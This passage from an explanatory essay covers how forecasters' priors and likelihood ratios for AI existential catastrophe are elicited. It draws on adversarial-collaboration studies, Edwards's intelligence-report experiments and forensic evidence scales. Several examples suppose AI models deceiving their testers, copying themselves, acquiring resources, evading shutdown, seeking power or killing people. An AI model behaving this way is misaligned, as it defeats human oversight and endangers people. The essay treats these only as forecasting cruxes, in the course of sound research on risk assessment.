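Asking about more evidence therefore makes the calculated prior less certain. Asking about less doesn't solve the problem, because whatever the forecaster leaves out stays in the prior. If Ruth forgets to mention the years without disaster, we divide by 22 instead of 11 and again get 0.5%, which is her prior already lowered by those years.

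Overlap between items of evidence also makes the calculated prior too low. The forecaster now at 30% started at 10%, but dividing her current odds by the separate likelihood ratios for the shutdown and the inquiry gives a prior of 2.8%.

Hindsight bias could produce errors too. Suppose Ruth originally thought the deceptions had a probability of 44% if U was true and 4% if it was false, a ratio of 11. Now that they have happened, both figures may seem too low to her. In Fischhoff's experiment, being told an outcome multiplied its odds by 1.2 to 3.5, with larger effects for less likely outcomes. Multiplying the odds for the 44% by 1.2 and those for the 4% by 3.5 gives probabilities of 49% and 13%. The ratio falls to 3.8, and the calculated prior is 2.8% instead of 1%. This extrapolates a long way from students reading about the Gurkas, but it gives a reason to expect errors that don't cancel.

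### Starting from a reference class

Forecasters often begin with a *base rate*, which is how often something has happened in a set of comparable cases, called a *reference class*. An interviewer can ask, "How often has a new technology caused a catastrophe on this scale?" The forecaster doesn't have to remember past beliefs to answer, but the interviewer largely determines the answer by choosing the reference class. A forecaster who is asked "How often has a species survived the arrival of a more intelligent one?" will probably start from a much higher risk.

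In 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together a sceptical group and a worried group who differed in much this way. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction of humanity unlikely. The worried group started from the fact that less intelligent species have often gone extinct after a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals did when humans reached new continents. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that humanity would survive alongside something smarter.

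One participant noticed that sceptics listed the steps needed for humanity to go extinct and multiplied their probabilities, while worried participants did the same for the steps needed for humanity to survive. With five independent steps at 50% each, the sceptics' method gives a 3% risk of extinction and the other method gives 97%.

Rosenberg and colleagues write that the groups "started with different priors". They base this account on what participants wrote and said while discussing AI risk, and present it as a set of observations. It is therefore better evidence of how people justified their forecasts than of what they believed before they knew anything about AI.

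At least one starting point also changed in response to evidence. A worried participant lowered their probability of existential catastrophe from 22.9% to 17.5% after finding that the history of other human species after *Homo sapiens* appeared was less bleak than they had thought. That corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 0.71. The comparison with extinct species could still be part of a prior held before considering evidence about AI, but it already depended on evidence about natural history.

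The groups must also disagree about how relevant those historical facts are to AI, because both groups know the facts themselves. Sceptics know that humans wiped out other species, and worried participants know that many feared technologies turned out to be harmless. Suppose the history of displaced species suggests a 30% risk and the history of new technologies suggests 0.1%. Someone who relies entirely on the first starts at 30%, like Tomas. Someone who gives the first a weight of 3% and the second a weight of 97% starts at about 1%, like Ruth. These weights are closer to what we usually mean by a prior than the base rates are, and they resemble the standards for judging evidence in Meacham's preferred reading.

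Yet the weights may already reflect evidence about AI. After watching models deceive their testers, Ruth might decide that AI resembles a rival species more than she once thought, and raise the weight of that comparison to 33%. Her "base rate" would then be 10%, which is her current credence, and an analyst who treated it as a prior would count the deceptions twice. The interviewer can catch this by asking for the rate in each class, then the weights, and then whether anything AI systems have done has changed those weights.

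## Ways of asking how strongly a piece of evidence counts

An interviewer can ask for a likelihood ratio in several ways. The forecaster in the earlier example gives U a probability of 10%, the crux C 20%, and U given C 30%. The table shows how this person would answer each kind of question if their answers were consistent.

| Question | Consistent answer |
|---|---|
| How probable is U now, and how probable would it be if C happened? | 10% and 30% |
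| How probable is C if U is true, and how probable if U is false? | 60% and 15.6% |
| How many times more probable is C if U is true? | About 3.9 |
| In words, how strongly would C support U? | "Weakly", on one scale that forensic scientists use |

Real answers may not match like this, because each question makes the forecaster imagine something different.

### Imagining that the event has happened

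With the first question, the forecaster imagines learning that C has happened and says how likely they would then think U is. The interviewer divides the odds on U given C by the current odds on U. FRI used this form in both of its studies of cruxes, and it resembles what people do when they read the news.

One weakness is that forecasters have to fill in the details of the event themselves, so two people may give likelihood ratios for different events. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that someone who expects AI to be dangerous may picture an alarming version of C, while a sceptic may picture one that only technically meets the definition. When they asked about a finding that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown, one sceptic replied that the answer might be "Yes, but only barely".

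The forecasting platform Metaculus uses a variant called a conditional pair, in which people forecast one event assuming that a second event happens, and again assuming that it doesn't. In one example (Metaculus, 2023), forecasters gave a 56% chance that the market value of Google's parent company would fall below $1 trillion if Bing won more than 5% of the search market, and a 44% chance if it didn't. The likelihood ratio of Bing's success also depends on how likely forecasters thought that success was. If they thought it very unlikely, their overall probability of the fall in value was already close to 44%, and the ratio was about 1.6. If they thought it nearly certain, their overall probability was close to 56%, and the ratio was about 1. Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition comes true, so nobody learns how good the other one was.

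### Starting from the outcome

The second question reverses the order. The forecaster imagines a future in which AI causes an existential catastrophe and says how probable C is in that future, then does the same for a future without one. The interviewer divides the first answer by the second and doesn't need to know P(U).

The psychologist Ward Edwards discovered how hard this is in the 1960s, while designing systems for the US Air Force to help officers judge whether an attack was coming. *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (Edwards, 1966) describes how he and his colleagues tried and failed to estimate such probabilities for 777 invented intelligence reports. The amount of detail in a report affected its probability more than its meaning did. A report that the cake at a diplomatic reception was decorated with candied flowers was more probable than one that specified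 candied edelweiss, whether or not war was coming.

Adding irrelevant detail to the description of a piece of evidence lowers its probability given catastrophe and its probability given a good future in the same proportion, so it shouldn't affect their ratio. But if a forecaster pictures a vague version of the evidence when thinking about catastrophe and a specific version when thinking about a good future, dividing one probability by the other won't give a meaningful likelihood ratio.

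"No catastrophe" is also hard to imagine, because it covers many different futures. Suppose C has a 1% chance of happening if AI progress stalls, and a 30% chance if powerful AI arrives and people keep control of it. A forecaster who thinks these are the only two ways to avoid a catastrophe, and that they are equally probable, should put P(C | not-U) at 15.5%. One who thinks the stall is nine times as probable should put it at 3.9%. If both put P(C | U) at 60%, their likelihood ratios are 3.9 and 15, even though they agree about what would happen in each kind of future. Edwards had the same problem with a hypothesis that covered every war he hadn't listed separately, and found it took a lot of explaining.

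Finally, people may confuse P(C | U) with P(U | C). If our forecaster made this mistake and said 30% instead of 60%, the ratio would fall from 3.9 to 1.9.

### Judging the ratio directly

Edwards's solution was what he called a probabilistic information processing system, or PIP, in which people directly judged a likelihood ratio for each report and a computer combined the ratios using Bayes' rule. He told them to decide first whether the report was more likely if a particular war was about to break out or if peace would continue, and then how many times more likely. He also told them to ignore how probable the war itself was.

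He tested the system in a simulation set in an imaginary 1975. After about ten hours of lessons on the politics of this world, he gave students an exam and kept the top 36, two of whom later dropped out. Each student worked through 18 scenarios of 60 reports each, and after every report compared each of five possible wars with continued peace. Each scenario started with odds of 5 to 1 in favour of peace over each war.

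Edwards split the students into four groups. Only the PIP group judged each report separately and let the computer combine the judgments. The other three groups updated their own overall conclusion as reports came in, stating it as odds, a probability, or a fair price for insurance against the war. He meant the insurance task to resemble the way commanders already worked.

| What students stated | Movement in log odds, compared with PIP | Odds on war when PIP's were 99 to 1 |
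|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of each report (PIP) | 100% | 99 to 1 |
| Odds on war | 42% | 4 to 1 |
| Probability of war | 39% | 4.6 to 1 |
| Price of insurance | 27% | 1.9 to 1 |

The groups largely agreed about which way the evidence pointed, and PIP's final odds correlated at 0.85 or higher with those of each other group. But where PIP arrived at a 99% chance of war, students who stated odds arrived at only 80%. This difference was already present in the individual steps, where a typical PIP student judged about 105 of 5,400 comparisons to have a ratio of more than 2 in either direction, while the answers of students in the other groups implied only 10 to 16 such ratios each.

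Edwards called PIP at least twice as efficient as its nearest competitor, meaning that it produced stronger conclusions from the same reports. This doesn't show that PIP was more accurate, because his team had invented the reports and so had no correct odds to compare the answers with. A method that exaggerated the strength of every report would also have rated as efficient.

The direct question works less well if people can see what their answers imply. In a second experiment, 11 of the students, eight of them new to the method, judged likelihood ratios. Six could see the computer's current conclusion as they worked, and their log odds moved only 65% as far as those of the other five. Edwards suspected that they were partly choosing ratios to produce the conclusion they wanted. An interviewer who shows a forecaster how each ratio changes their p(doom) might get the same result.

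### Conservatism and its causes

Edwards had expected PIP to produce stronger conclusions because, in earlier experiments, people had revised their beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires. He called this tendency *conservatism*. In one of these experiments, he and Lawrence Phillips told people about two kinds of bag, one containing mostly blue poker chips and the other mostly red. They chose a bag at random, drew chips one by one, returning each to the bag, and asked after each draw how probable it was that the bag was mostly blue. When they had drawn 25 more blue chips than red, people put the probability at 80–90%, although the correct answer was above 99.99%.

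Researchers proposed different explanations for this. People might underestimate how strongly each chip counts as evidence, or judge each chip correctly but combine the evidence badly. They might also reach roughly the right belief but avoid extreme numbers when reporting it.

To compare the first two explanations, Phillips needed evidence whose strength he could measure and his subjects would have to judge. He recruited six editors of a student newspaper and counted how often various pairs of letters began and ended words in their editorials. For example, "th" was about 12 times as common at the beginning of a word as at the end. The editors judged this ratio for 30 pairs. They also saw pairs drawn ten at a time, either all from the beginnings of words or all from the ends, and gave the odds on each possibility.

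Combining the editors' ratios by Bayes' rule gave odds that were roughly comparable to the correct ones, sometimes more extreme and sometimes less, and far better than the odds the editors gave directly. If the editors had underestimated each piece of evidence, the combined odds would have been too weak. This suggests that the main difficulty was combining the evidence, at least for six people judging something they knew unusually well.

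Other results complicate this explanation. In the poker chip experiments, people gave more extreme answers when they stated odds instead of probabilities, so some of the conservatism must come from how people report their beliefs. In some simulated threat assessments from the same period, people erred in the opposite direction, giving higher probabilities than the evidence justified. When Kaplan, Lichtenstein and Newman made a simulated bombing exercise more complicated, a PIP did slightly worse than direct judgment, apparently because people pictured the bombing more simply than the researchers intended.

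People can also overestimate weak evidence and underestimate strong evidence. With bags split 55–45, a group of 12 people moved their log odds 42% further than Bayes' rule requires. With bags split 85–15, they moved only about a third as far as they should have.

If forecasters mainly have trouble combining evidence, they shouldn't be affected much when they imagine a single crux, but might be when they imagine several at once. In FRI's follow-up survey of sceptical superforecasters, four bad outcomes together raised P(U) far less than the figures for each outcome alone would suggest. Overlap between the cruxes could explain much of that gap, but conservatism would also produce one. To distinguish the two explanations, an interviewer could ask for each crux's likelihood ratio assuming the previous ones had already happened, then do the multiplication for the forecaster.

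### Using words instead of numbers

Forensic scientists have to tell courts how strongly a piece of evidence supports one side's account. Marquis, Biedermann and colleagues (2016), in *Discussion on how to implement a verbal scale in a forensic laboratory*, report that the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes recommends likelihood ratios for this purpose. British standards let experts state the ratio in numbers or words. Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013), in *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, ran two experiments on how people interpret each format.

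*Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, an article from the National Association of Science Writers, describes an experiment in which Martire gave mock jurors statements of how strong the evidence was. Those who read that the likelihood ratio was 4.5 became slightly more confident that the defendant was guilty, as they should have, but those who read the equivalent phrase, "weak or limited" evidence, became less confident. More than half of the participants made this mistake, which psychologists call the *weak evidence effect*.

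The jurors may have confused the strength of the evidence with the probability of guilt. If "weak support for guilt" sounds like "guilt is improbable", it seems to favour the defendant. Alternatively, they may have assumed that the prosecution would present its best evidence, so weak evidence suggests it has nothing stronger. This second inference is sometimes reasonable. Similarly, a laboratory that reports "limited evidence" of deception in a new model could reassure readers who expected worse or misunderstood the phrase, even if the finding is slightly alarming.

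A researcher who asked forecasters of AI risk to choose a phrase would have to convert it into a number, and the forensic scale would be a poor way to do that. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4.5 would move our forecaster from 10% to 33%, which most people would not call a weak effect. According to NASW, "moderately strong" corresponded to a ratio of 450, which would move the same forecaster to 98%. Most cruxes about AI would therefore fall at the bottom of the scale.

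People can misjudge the strength of evidence even when it is given as a number. The mock jurors found likelihood ratios of 450 and 495,000 about equally incriminating, though one is over a thousand times the other. This is nearly right for someone who starts at 10%, because both ratios lead to near-certainty. But for someone who starts at 0.1%, as many sceptics about AI risk do, a ratio of 450 leads to 31% and a ratio of 495,000 leads to 99.8%.

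### Warnings that also reduce the danger

A future event can change the risk from AI as well as provide evidence about it, whereas a poker chip is evidence about the bag it came from and doesn't change what is in the bag. If an AI system killed a large number of people, we would learn that such systems are dangerous, and governments might respond by making them safer. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "warning shots". One sceptic in their study expected a similar response to a milder warning. If AI models were found to be able to copy themselves and evade shutdown, the sceptic said, this "likely would lead humans to ramp up alignment and guardrail efforts".

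In a hypothetical set of 100 equally probable futures, AI is hard to control in 20 and easy to control in 80. A warning shot occurs in 10 of the 20 hard-to-control futures and in 10 of the 80 others. Catastrophe follows in 8 of the 10 hard-to-control futures without a warning shot, but in only 2 of the 10 with one, because people respond to it. The 80 futures where AI is easy to control all end well.

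A catastrophe occurs in 10 of the 100 futures, so the probability of catastrophe, P(U), is 10%. A warning shot occurs in 20, of which 2 end in catastrophe, so the probability of catastrophe given a warning shot, P(U | C), is also 10%. But a warning shot is four times as probable if AI is hard to control, so it raises the probability that AI is hard to control from 20% to 50%. It is strong evidence of danger, but the response to it reduces the risk by just enough to keep the probability of catastrophe at 10%.

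Asking for P(C | U) and P(C | not-U) doesn't help, because both are 20% and the likelihood ratio for U is still 1. A forecaster asked directly for the ratio might say 4 because they are thinking about whether AI is hard to control instead of whether AI causes a catastrophe.

Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that participants could interpret their conditional question in two ways. Under the "all-things-considered" reading, a forecaster includes everything C would reveal about the world, while under the "all-else-equal" reading they consider only what C would cause. For instance, new regulation might reduce the risk, but its passage could also be a sign that AI had become frightening enough for governments to act. The researchers think, based on participants' explanations, that most adopted the all-things-considered reading.

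The answers about warning shots were still unstable. One question concerned two separate events in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people by 2030. The worried group's median P(U | C) was 37% when members spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour on another version of it. Their median P(U) was 25% at the start of the study and 20% at the end, so the same kind of event appeared to raise the risk in the first version and lower it in the second. They may have thought more about society's response when they had more time, but the second version was also more carefully defined, which could have affected their answers.

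The same group's median also stayed at 25% when members supposed that METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar organisation had found that models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. One member added ten percentage points because the finding would mean powerful AI was closer. Another became less worried because it would show that testers could catch the behaviour. A third expected both a better policy response and faster progress, and didn't know which would matter more. Someone who saw only the median might conclude that the group thought the finding unimportant.

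An interviewer can separate the effects by stating what the forecaster should hold fixed. The answers below are for the example with 100 futures.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| "Suppose a warning shot has happened. Considering all it would tell you and how people would respond, how probable is U?" | 10% |
| "Suppose a warning shot has happened, but nobody changes anything in response. How probable is U?" | 40% |
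| "Suppose a warning shot happens by chance, and tells you nothing about how hard AI is to control. How probable is U?" | 4% |

The second answer isolates the warning shot as a sign of danger, and the third isolates it as a cause of safety. We should compare the third answer with the 16% that would apply if no warning shot could happen in any future.

Both questions require the forecaster to imagine something odd, since governments would hardly ignore a mass killing. An interviewer could instead ask how much a warning shot would change the probability that AI is hard to control, and then how probable a catastrophe would be if it is, with and without a warning shot. In the example, the forecaster would say that a warning shot raises the probability that AI is hard to control from 20% to 50%, and that the risk of catastrophe if it is hard to control is 20% with a warning shot and 80% without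 one. These situations are easier to imagine, but the interviewer first has to define "hard to control" precisely enough that forecasters interpret it the same way.

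## What forecasters' conditional answers about AI risk have shown

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues asked 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk to look for cruxes that would resolve by 2030 and change their forecasts. The answers show which events each side says would matter to it, and how hard it is to find one that would settle the disagreement.

### Eight weeks of argument

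The eleven sceptics came from the 2022 tournament, where each had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1%. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The eleven people in the worried group were AI safety researchers and generalists with knowledge of AI, whom the organisers expected to give more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, suggested the first candidates. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so we can't infer anything about researchers in general from the size of the gap between the groups.

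U was an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept either world GDP below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years.

Participants argued on an online forum and in paired video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view before looking for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants and organisers produced about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions for "flash" forecasts of about ten minutes and four questions for forecasts of about an hour.

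For each crux, participants gave P(C) and then answered the question "Conditional on this question resolving positively ..." The researchers calculated P(U | not-C) from the other answers instead of asking participants for it.

The sceptics' median P(U) rose from 0.10% to 0.12% over the eight weeks, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The worried group's odds fell from about 330 times the sceptics' to about 210 times. Some of this change came from outside the discussion. Of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4.

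Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the groups moved so little. In a survey at the end, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side did. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the study pointed out one notable omission. The worried group listed the argument that survival requires many things to go right, but the sceptics' summary of that group's case left it out.

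Academics who run joint studies with their opponents report somewhat more change in beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed said someone had updated their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One respondent objected to the question, saying "Scientists' priors are not relevant for science!"

### What a crux is worth to one person

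To compare cruxes, Rosenberg and colleagues used the *value of information* (VOI), which measures how much a forecaster expects to learn about U from finding out whether C happens. It is based on the log score, the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. If learning something moves a forecaster's probability of U from p to q, the improvement they then expect in their log score is

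gain(q, p) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The VOI weights the gain from each possible outcome of the crux by how probable the forecaster thinks that outcome is:

VOI = P(C) × gain(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not-C) × gain(P(U | not-C), P(U))

The researchers illustrate the measure with two invented forecasters. For the worried one, the gain is 0.123 if C happens and 0.0057 if it doesn't. Weighting these by 20% and 80% gives 0.029 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. An oracle who revealed whether U was true would be worth 0.562 nats to this person, so the crux is worth about 5.2% as much.

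| | Worried forecaster | Sceptical forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| P(U) | 25% | 1% |
| P(C) | 20% | 20% |
| P(U) if C happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| P(U) if C doesn't happen | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Likelihood ratio of C | 0.20 | 3.45 |
| Likelihood ratio of not-C | 1.27 | 0.41 |
| VOI in nats | 0.029 | 0.0053 |
| VOI as a share of an oracle | 5.2% | 9.5% |

The sceptic's crux has less than a fifth of the VOI of the other crux, but it provides a larger share of the VOI an oracle would, because someone at 1% is already nearly certain and even an oracle could tell them little. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore report both figures. A low P(U) also limits how likely a forecaster can think a big change is. Someone at 0.1% can't coherently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will ever move above 1%.

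The likelihood ratios show that C would lower the worried forecaster's probability and raise the sceptic's, but the VOI doesn't show this. If C would instead raise the worried forecaster's probability from 25% to 47%, the likelihood ratio would be 2.7 rather than 0.20, but the VOI would still be about 0.029. Like a single p(doom), a VOI merges several things that a researcher might want to know separately. It helps researchers choose which questions to investigate, but is of little use for describing what a person believes.

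A crux can also score low even though one of its outcomes would be strong evidence. A sceptic who gave that group's median answers about METR's evaluations would put P(U) at 0.1%, and would raise it to 1% if evaluators found models able to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. That finding has a likelihood ratio of about 10, but the crux is worth only about 1.8% of an oracle because the sceptic gives the finding a 1% chance. Rosenberg and colleagues list such events separately as "red flags".

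The two invented forecasters illustrate real results. The median participant's most informative crux was 5.3% as informative as an oracle in the worried group and 9.5% as informative among the sceptics. These figures are probably too high, because picking the largest of more than thirty hurried estimates favours overestimates.

### Whether a crux would bring two people together

The researchers' other measure, the *value of discrimination* (VOD), compares two people's disagreement now with the disagreement expected once the crux resolves. They define disagreement as what each person would gain in log score by adopting the other's view, if the other is right. For probabilities a and b, the two gains add up to

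disagreement = (a − b) × (log odds of a − log odds of b)

so it is large when the two people are far apart both in percentage points and on the logarithmic scale. A crux is *convergent* if the expected disagreement is smaller than the present one and *divergent* if it is larger.

METR's evaluations were the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a worried participant, counting both the flash and longer versions of the question. On the longer version, the pair with the median result was two participants the researchers call Blake and Yael.

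| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (worried) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(U) now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| P(C) | 15% | 31.5% | |
| P(U) if C happens | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| P(U) if C doesn't happen | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Rosenberg and colleagues need a single probability for the crux to calculate the expected disagreement, so they take the geometric mean of the two people's odds, which gives 22%. Expected disagreement then falls by 5.35%. They apply this percentage to the gap of 22.7 points and report that it would shrink to about 21.5. Weighting the two possible gaps directly by their probabilities gives 21.7.

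Even this modest narrowing depends on the compromise figure of 22%. At Yael's own 31.5%, the expected gap is 22.7 points, the same as now. At Blake's 15%, it is 20.9. Coherent forecasters can't expect their own probability to move in a particular direction, because if they did they should move it already. So Yael expects no net change in her probability. Blake thinks good news is more likely than she does, so he expects her probability to fall. The crux brings them closer only to the extent that he is right about the evaluations.

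Cruxes resolve much more disagreement between people who disagree mainly about whether the crux will happen. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine Alice, who puts the probability of extinction at 1%, and Bob, who puts it at 40%. Both would raise their estimate to 90% if AI caused an economic explosion by 2030, and both would drop below 1% if it didn't. Alice gives the explosion a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Learning by 2030 whether it had happened would remove almost all of their disagreement.

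Alice and Bob's answers also show that a likelihood ratio depends on how much someone expects an event as well as how they interpret it. Alice's ratio for the explosion is about 890 and Bob's is 13.5, though they agree about how dangerous the world would be with it and without it. She thinks the explosion is very unlikely and he half expects it, so her current estimate of the danger is lower and would have to rise much further to reach the same level. A researcher who compared only their ratios would wrongly conclude that they interpret the evidence differently.

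The study's participants were not much like Alice and Bob. If evaluators find no dangerous abilities of this kind by 2030, the worried group's median would fall only from 25% to 22.8%, which is still more than 200 times the sceptics' figure. Some of the disagreement about the crux may also come from different interpretations of it. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement was unsure how to interpret the criteria, and argued that on one reading, models that need specialised hardware would find part of them far harder to meet.

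The most divergent crux was whether, by 2030, at least three of five named alignment researchers would say that their own probability of catastrophe had halved. Alignment researchers work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In the median pair, Riley put the probability of catastrophe at 30% and Claire put it at 0.0000001%. Riley gave the event a 20% chance and would lower the 30% to 15% if it happened, which implies a rise to 33.8% if it didn't. Claire gave the event a 1% chance and wouldn't change her forecast either way. The calculation uses a compromise probability of only about 5% for the event, so it gives most weight to the outcome in which Riley becomes more worried, and the pair's expected disagreement grows by about 10%. Riley, who gave the event a 20% chance, would expect no change in the gap.

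### Events that would change few minds

Of the 37 cruxes, 17 had a median VOI of zero for the sceptics and 7 did for the worried group. Six had a median of zero for both groups, including whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030 and whether the US government would require developers to test AI systems before deploying them.

A median of zero means that at least half the group would keep the same forecast whichever way the crux resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, which contains the study's data and code, gives the example of Eve, a sceptic who put U at 3% and gave a 15% chance to a cyberattack that killed or injured at least a hundred people. Her forecast for U would stay at 3% if the attack happened. She considers such an attack equally probable whether or not a catastrophe is coming, so its likelihood ratio for her is 1.

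People can disagree sharply about an event that has no bearing on their dispute. The worried group's median probability of compulsory testing was 80% and the sceptics' was 10%. In 2030 one side will have been badly wrong, but most of them said the outcome would not change their P(U).

Some questions were poor tests of important issues. Both groups thought it important whether AI systems tend to pursue goals such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, whatever their other aims. But a question about whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this had a median value of information (VOI) of zero in both groups. One worried participant wrote that it "is not very difficult to demonstrate", so a "yes" would be unsurprising. A question about whether developers would try to disable an expensive system because it had sought power had a higher VOI, particularly in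 the worried group.

As with METR's evaluations, the median sometimes stayed steady while members' forecasts moved in opposite directions. The participants considered whether world GDP would exceed its previous record by 15% in some year before 2070. The worried group's median P(U) if this happened was 26%, barely above their initial 25%. Yet this was the most informative question in the study for them, with a median VOI of 8.9% of an oracle's. Five of them thought such growth would raise the risk, and six thought it would lower it. Some participants took it as a sign that AI had become dangerously powerful, others as a sign that people had learned to control it. Forecasters who agree that AI will transform the economy may therefore draw opposite conclusions about risk, and a debate about the growth rate alone would not reveal this.

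For both groups, the most informative crux resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the worried group, it was the question about the five alignment researchers. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster in 2030 would put the probability of extinction at 5% or more. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would be more likely to treat their peers' change of mind as a sign of surprising new information than to simply defer to them. If so, these answers identify a likelihood ratio for peers being convinced by something, but not for the thing that convinced them. An interviewer could ask forecasters what they imagine had changed their peers' minds.

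### How far to trust the rankings

With only eleven people in each group, a crux might rank highly because of who happened to take part. To test this, Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly drew eleven people at random from the original participants, allowing the same person to be drawn more than once, and recalculated each crux's median VOI each time.

In the worried group, the question about economic growth ranked above almost every other question in every sample, and the one about alignment researchers did nearly as well. The order was less reliable lower in the ranking. Among the sceptics, most of the order was noise. Their top question, about superforecasters changing their minds, ranked above each of the others in about 75% of samples. The sixth, about AI regulation, ranked above the seventh in only about half the samples, as would be expected by chance.

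This method treats every answer as exact and tests only how much the choice of participants matters. The answers were also unstable. The organisers asked about METR's evaluations twice, with slightly different wording.

| Median answer | Ten-minute version | One-hour version |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group: P(C) | 40% | 25% |
| Worried group: P(U) if C happens | 20% | 25% |
| Sceptics: P(C) | 1% | 1% |
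| Sceptics: P(U) if C happens | 0.25% | 1% |

For a sceptic starting at 0.1%, these medians imply a likelihood ratio of 2.5 in the short version and 10 in the long one. If fifty more minutes of thought typically changes the ratio fourfold, most of the sceptics' answers to the flash questions give only a rough idea of how strongly an event would count as evidence.

### If the other side is right about what will happen

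The two groups often disagreed about how probable a crux was, and VOI depends on that probability. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore recalculated each group's VOI using the other group's P(C), keeping the conditional answers unchanged.

When the worried group's probabilities were substituted for the sceptics' own, METR's evaluations rose from eighth to second among the sceptics' cruxes, and the evaluations' median VOI increased more than a hundredfold. If the worried group is right about what AI will soon be able to do, the sceptics would, by their own answers, learn far more from these evaluations than they expect. With the sceptics' probabilities, a "warning shot" fell from seventh to sixteenth among the worried group's cruxes, because the sceptics gave it a 3% chance and the worried group 17%.

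The researchers never asked participants to predict the other group's answers. They present the results as how each group expects the other to update, but the results can't show how well either group understands what would change the other's mind. A worried participant might wrongly believe that no evaluation would persuade a sceptic, and the calculation wouldn't reveal the mistake. To test this, an interviewer could ask each person how the median member of the other group would answer the conditional question, then compare the prediction with the actual median answer.

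The recalculation shows where the two sides could usefully bet. A large difference between a crux's two rankings means that one side expects the other to be surprised. But a bet on the crux would settle only who was right about C, not whether the loser had correctly judged what C implies about U.

### Questions from interviews with experts

The cruxes in the 2023 study came out of a debate. McCaslin and colleagues tried to find cruxes more systematically by interviewing three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as the population falling below 5,000. They then named events that would change this probability substantially and had at least a 10% chance of happening, in some cases assuming that an earlier event had happened. Linked in this way, the events form a branching diagram,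 which the researchers call a *conditional tree*.

They turned the events into 75 forecasting questions. Using answers from eight superforecasters, they compared thirteen of these with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two popular platforms. Nine of the thirteen had a higher VOI than all ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = .025, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in forty if the two kinds of question were equally informative). Among questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, those from the interviews were on average eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

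| Most informative questions from interviews | Mean share of an oracle | Most informative questions from platforms | Mean share of an oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% | Success of "superalignment" | 0.28% |
| AI systems lock many people out of voting, travel or their money | 3.55% | An AI passes a version of the Turing test | 0.27% |
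| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% | Brain emulation | 0.23% |

McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that forecasting platforms don't choose questions for what they reveal about extinction risk. People forecast whether an AI will pass the Turing test because they find the answer interesting in itself. The comparison shows that popular questions are a poor guide to AI risk, which is useful to know if someone proposes using them to monitor that risk. It is weaker evidence for the value of interviews in particular, because the study didn't compare them with another method designed to find informative questions.

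The means also depend heavily on individuals. The superforecaster in the earlier example would go from 0.1% to 10% after a mass lockout, so for that person the crux is worth about 25% of an oracle. Averaged over eight people, this contributes about 3.1 percentage points of the 3.55% in the table, so the crux must have been worth very little for most of the others. Rosenberg and colleagues reported medians, which a single person can't move so far, so the percentages from the two studies are not comparable.

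Concrete harms from AI made up 20% of the topics experts raised in the interviews and 7% of those on the platforms. Alignment made up 20% and 12% respectively. The eight superforecasters valued questions about concrete harms, while the experts who rated questions were also interested in whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI. The sceptics and the worried group had differed in a similar way in 2023. But because the experts were also the worried group and the superforecasters were the sceptics, McCaslin and colleagues can't tell whether the difference comes from expertise, forecasting skill or level of worry.

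### Risk at a given level of AI capability

Several cruxes in the 2023 study were about what AI systems would be able to do by 2030, so they show how forecasters connect measured capabilities with catastrophe. Each figure below is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not be consistent with each other in the way one person's answers would be.

| What happens by 2030 | Worried group's P(U) if it does, and if not | Sceptics' P(U) if it does, and if not |
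|---|---|---|
| An AI reliably writes more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 25%, 16% | 0.12%, 0.12% |
| An AI creates and deploys new AI software by itself | 30%, 20.7% | 0.21%, 0.10% |
| The computing power needed for top performance in a major field falls a hundredfold within a month | 32%, 23.1% | 0.30%, 0.10% |
| Evaluators find that models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25%, 22.8% | 1%, 0.10% |

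The sceptics would barely change their forecasts if AI became skilled at programming, but would raise them tenfold if evaluators showed that AI had dangerous abilities. Many of them distrusted theoretical arguments for AI risk and wanted to see real examples. The worried group would change their forecasts more in response to the programming result than to the evaluations, and mostly if AI fell short. They gave AI a 65% chance of reaching that level of skill, so success would confirm what they already believed, while failure would suggest that AI was progressing more slowly than they feared.

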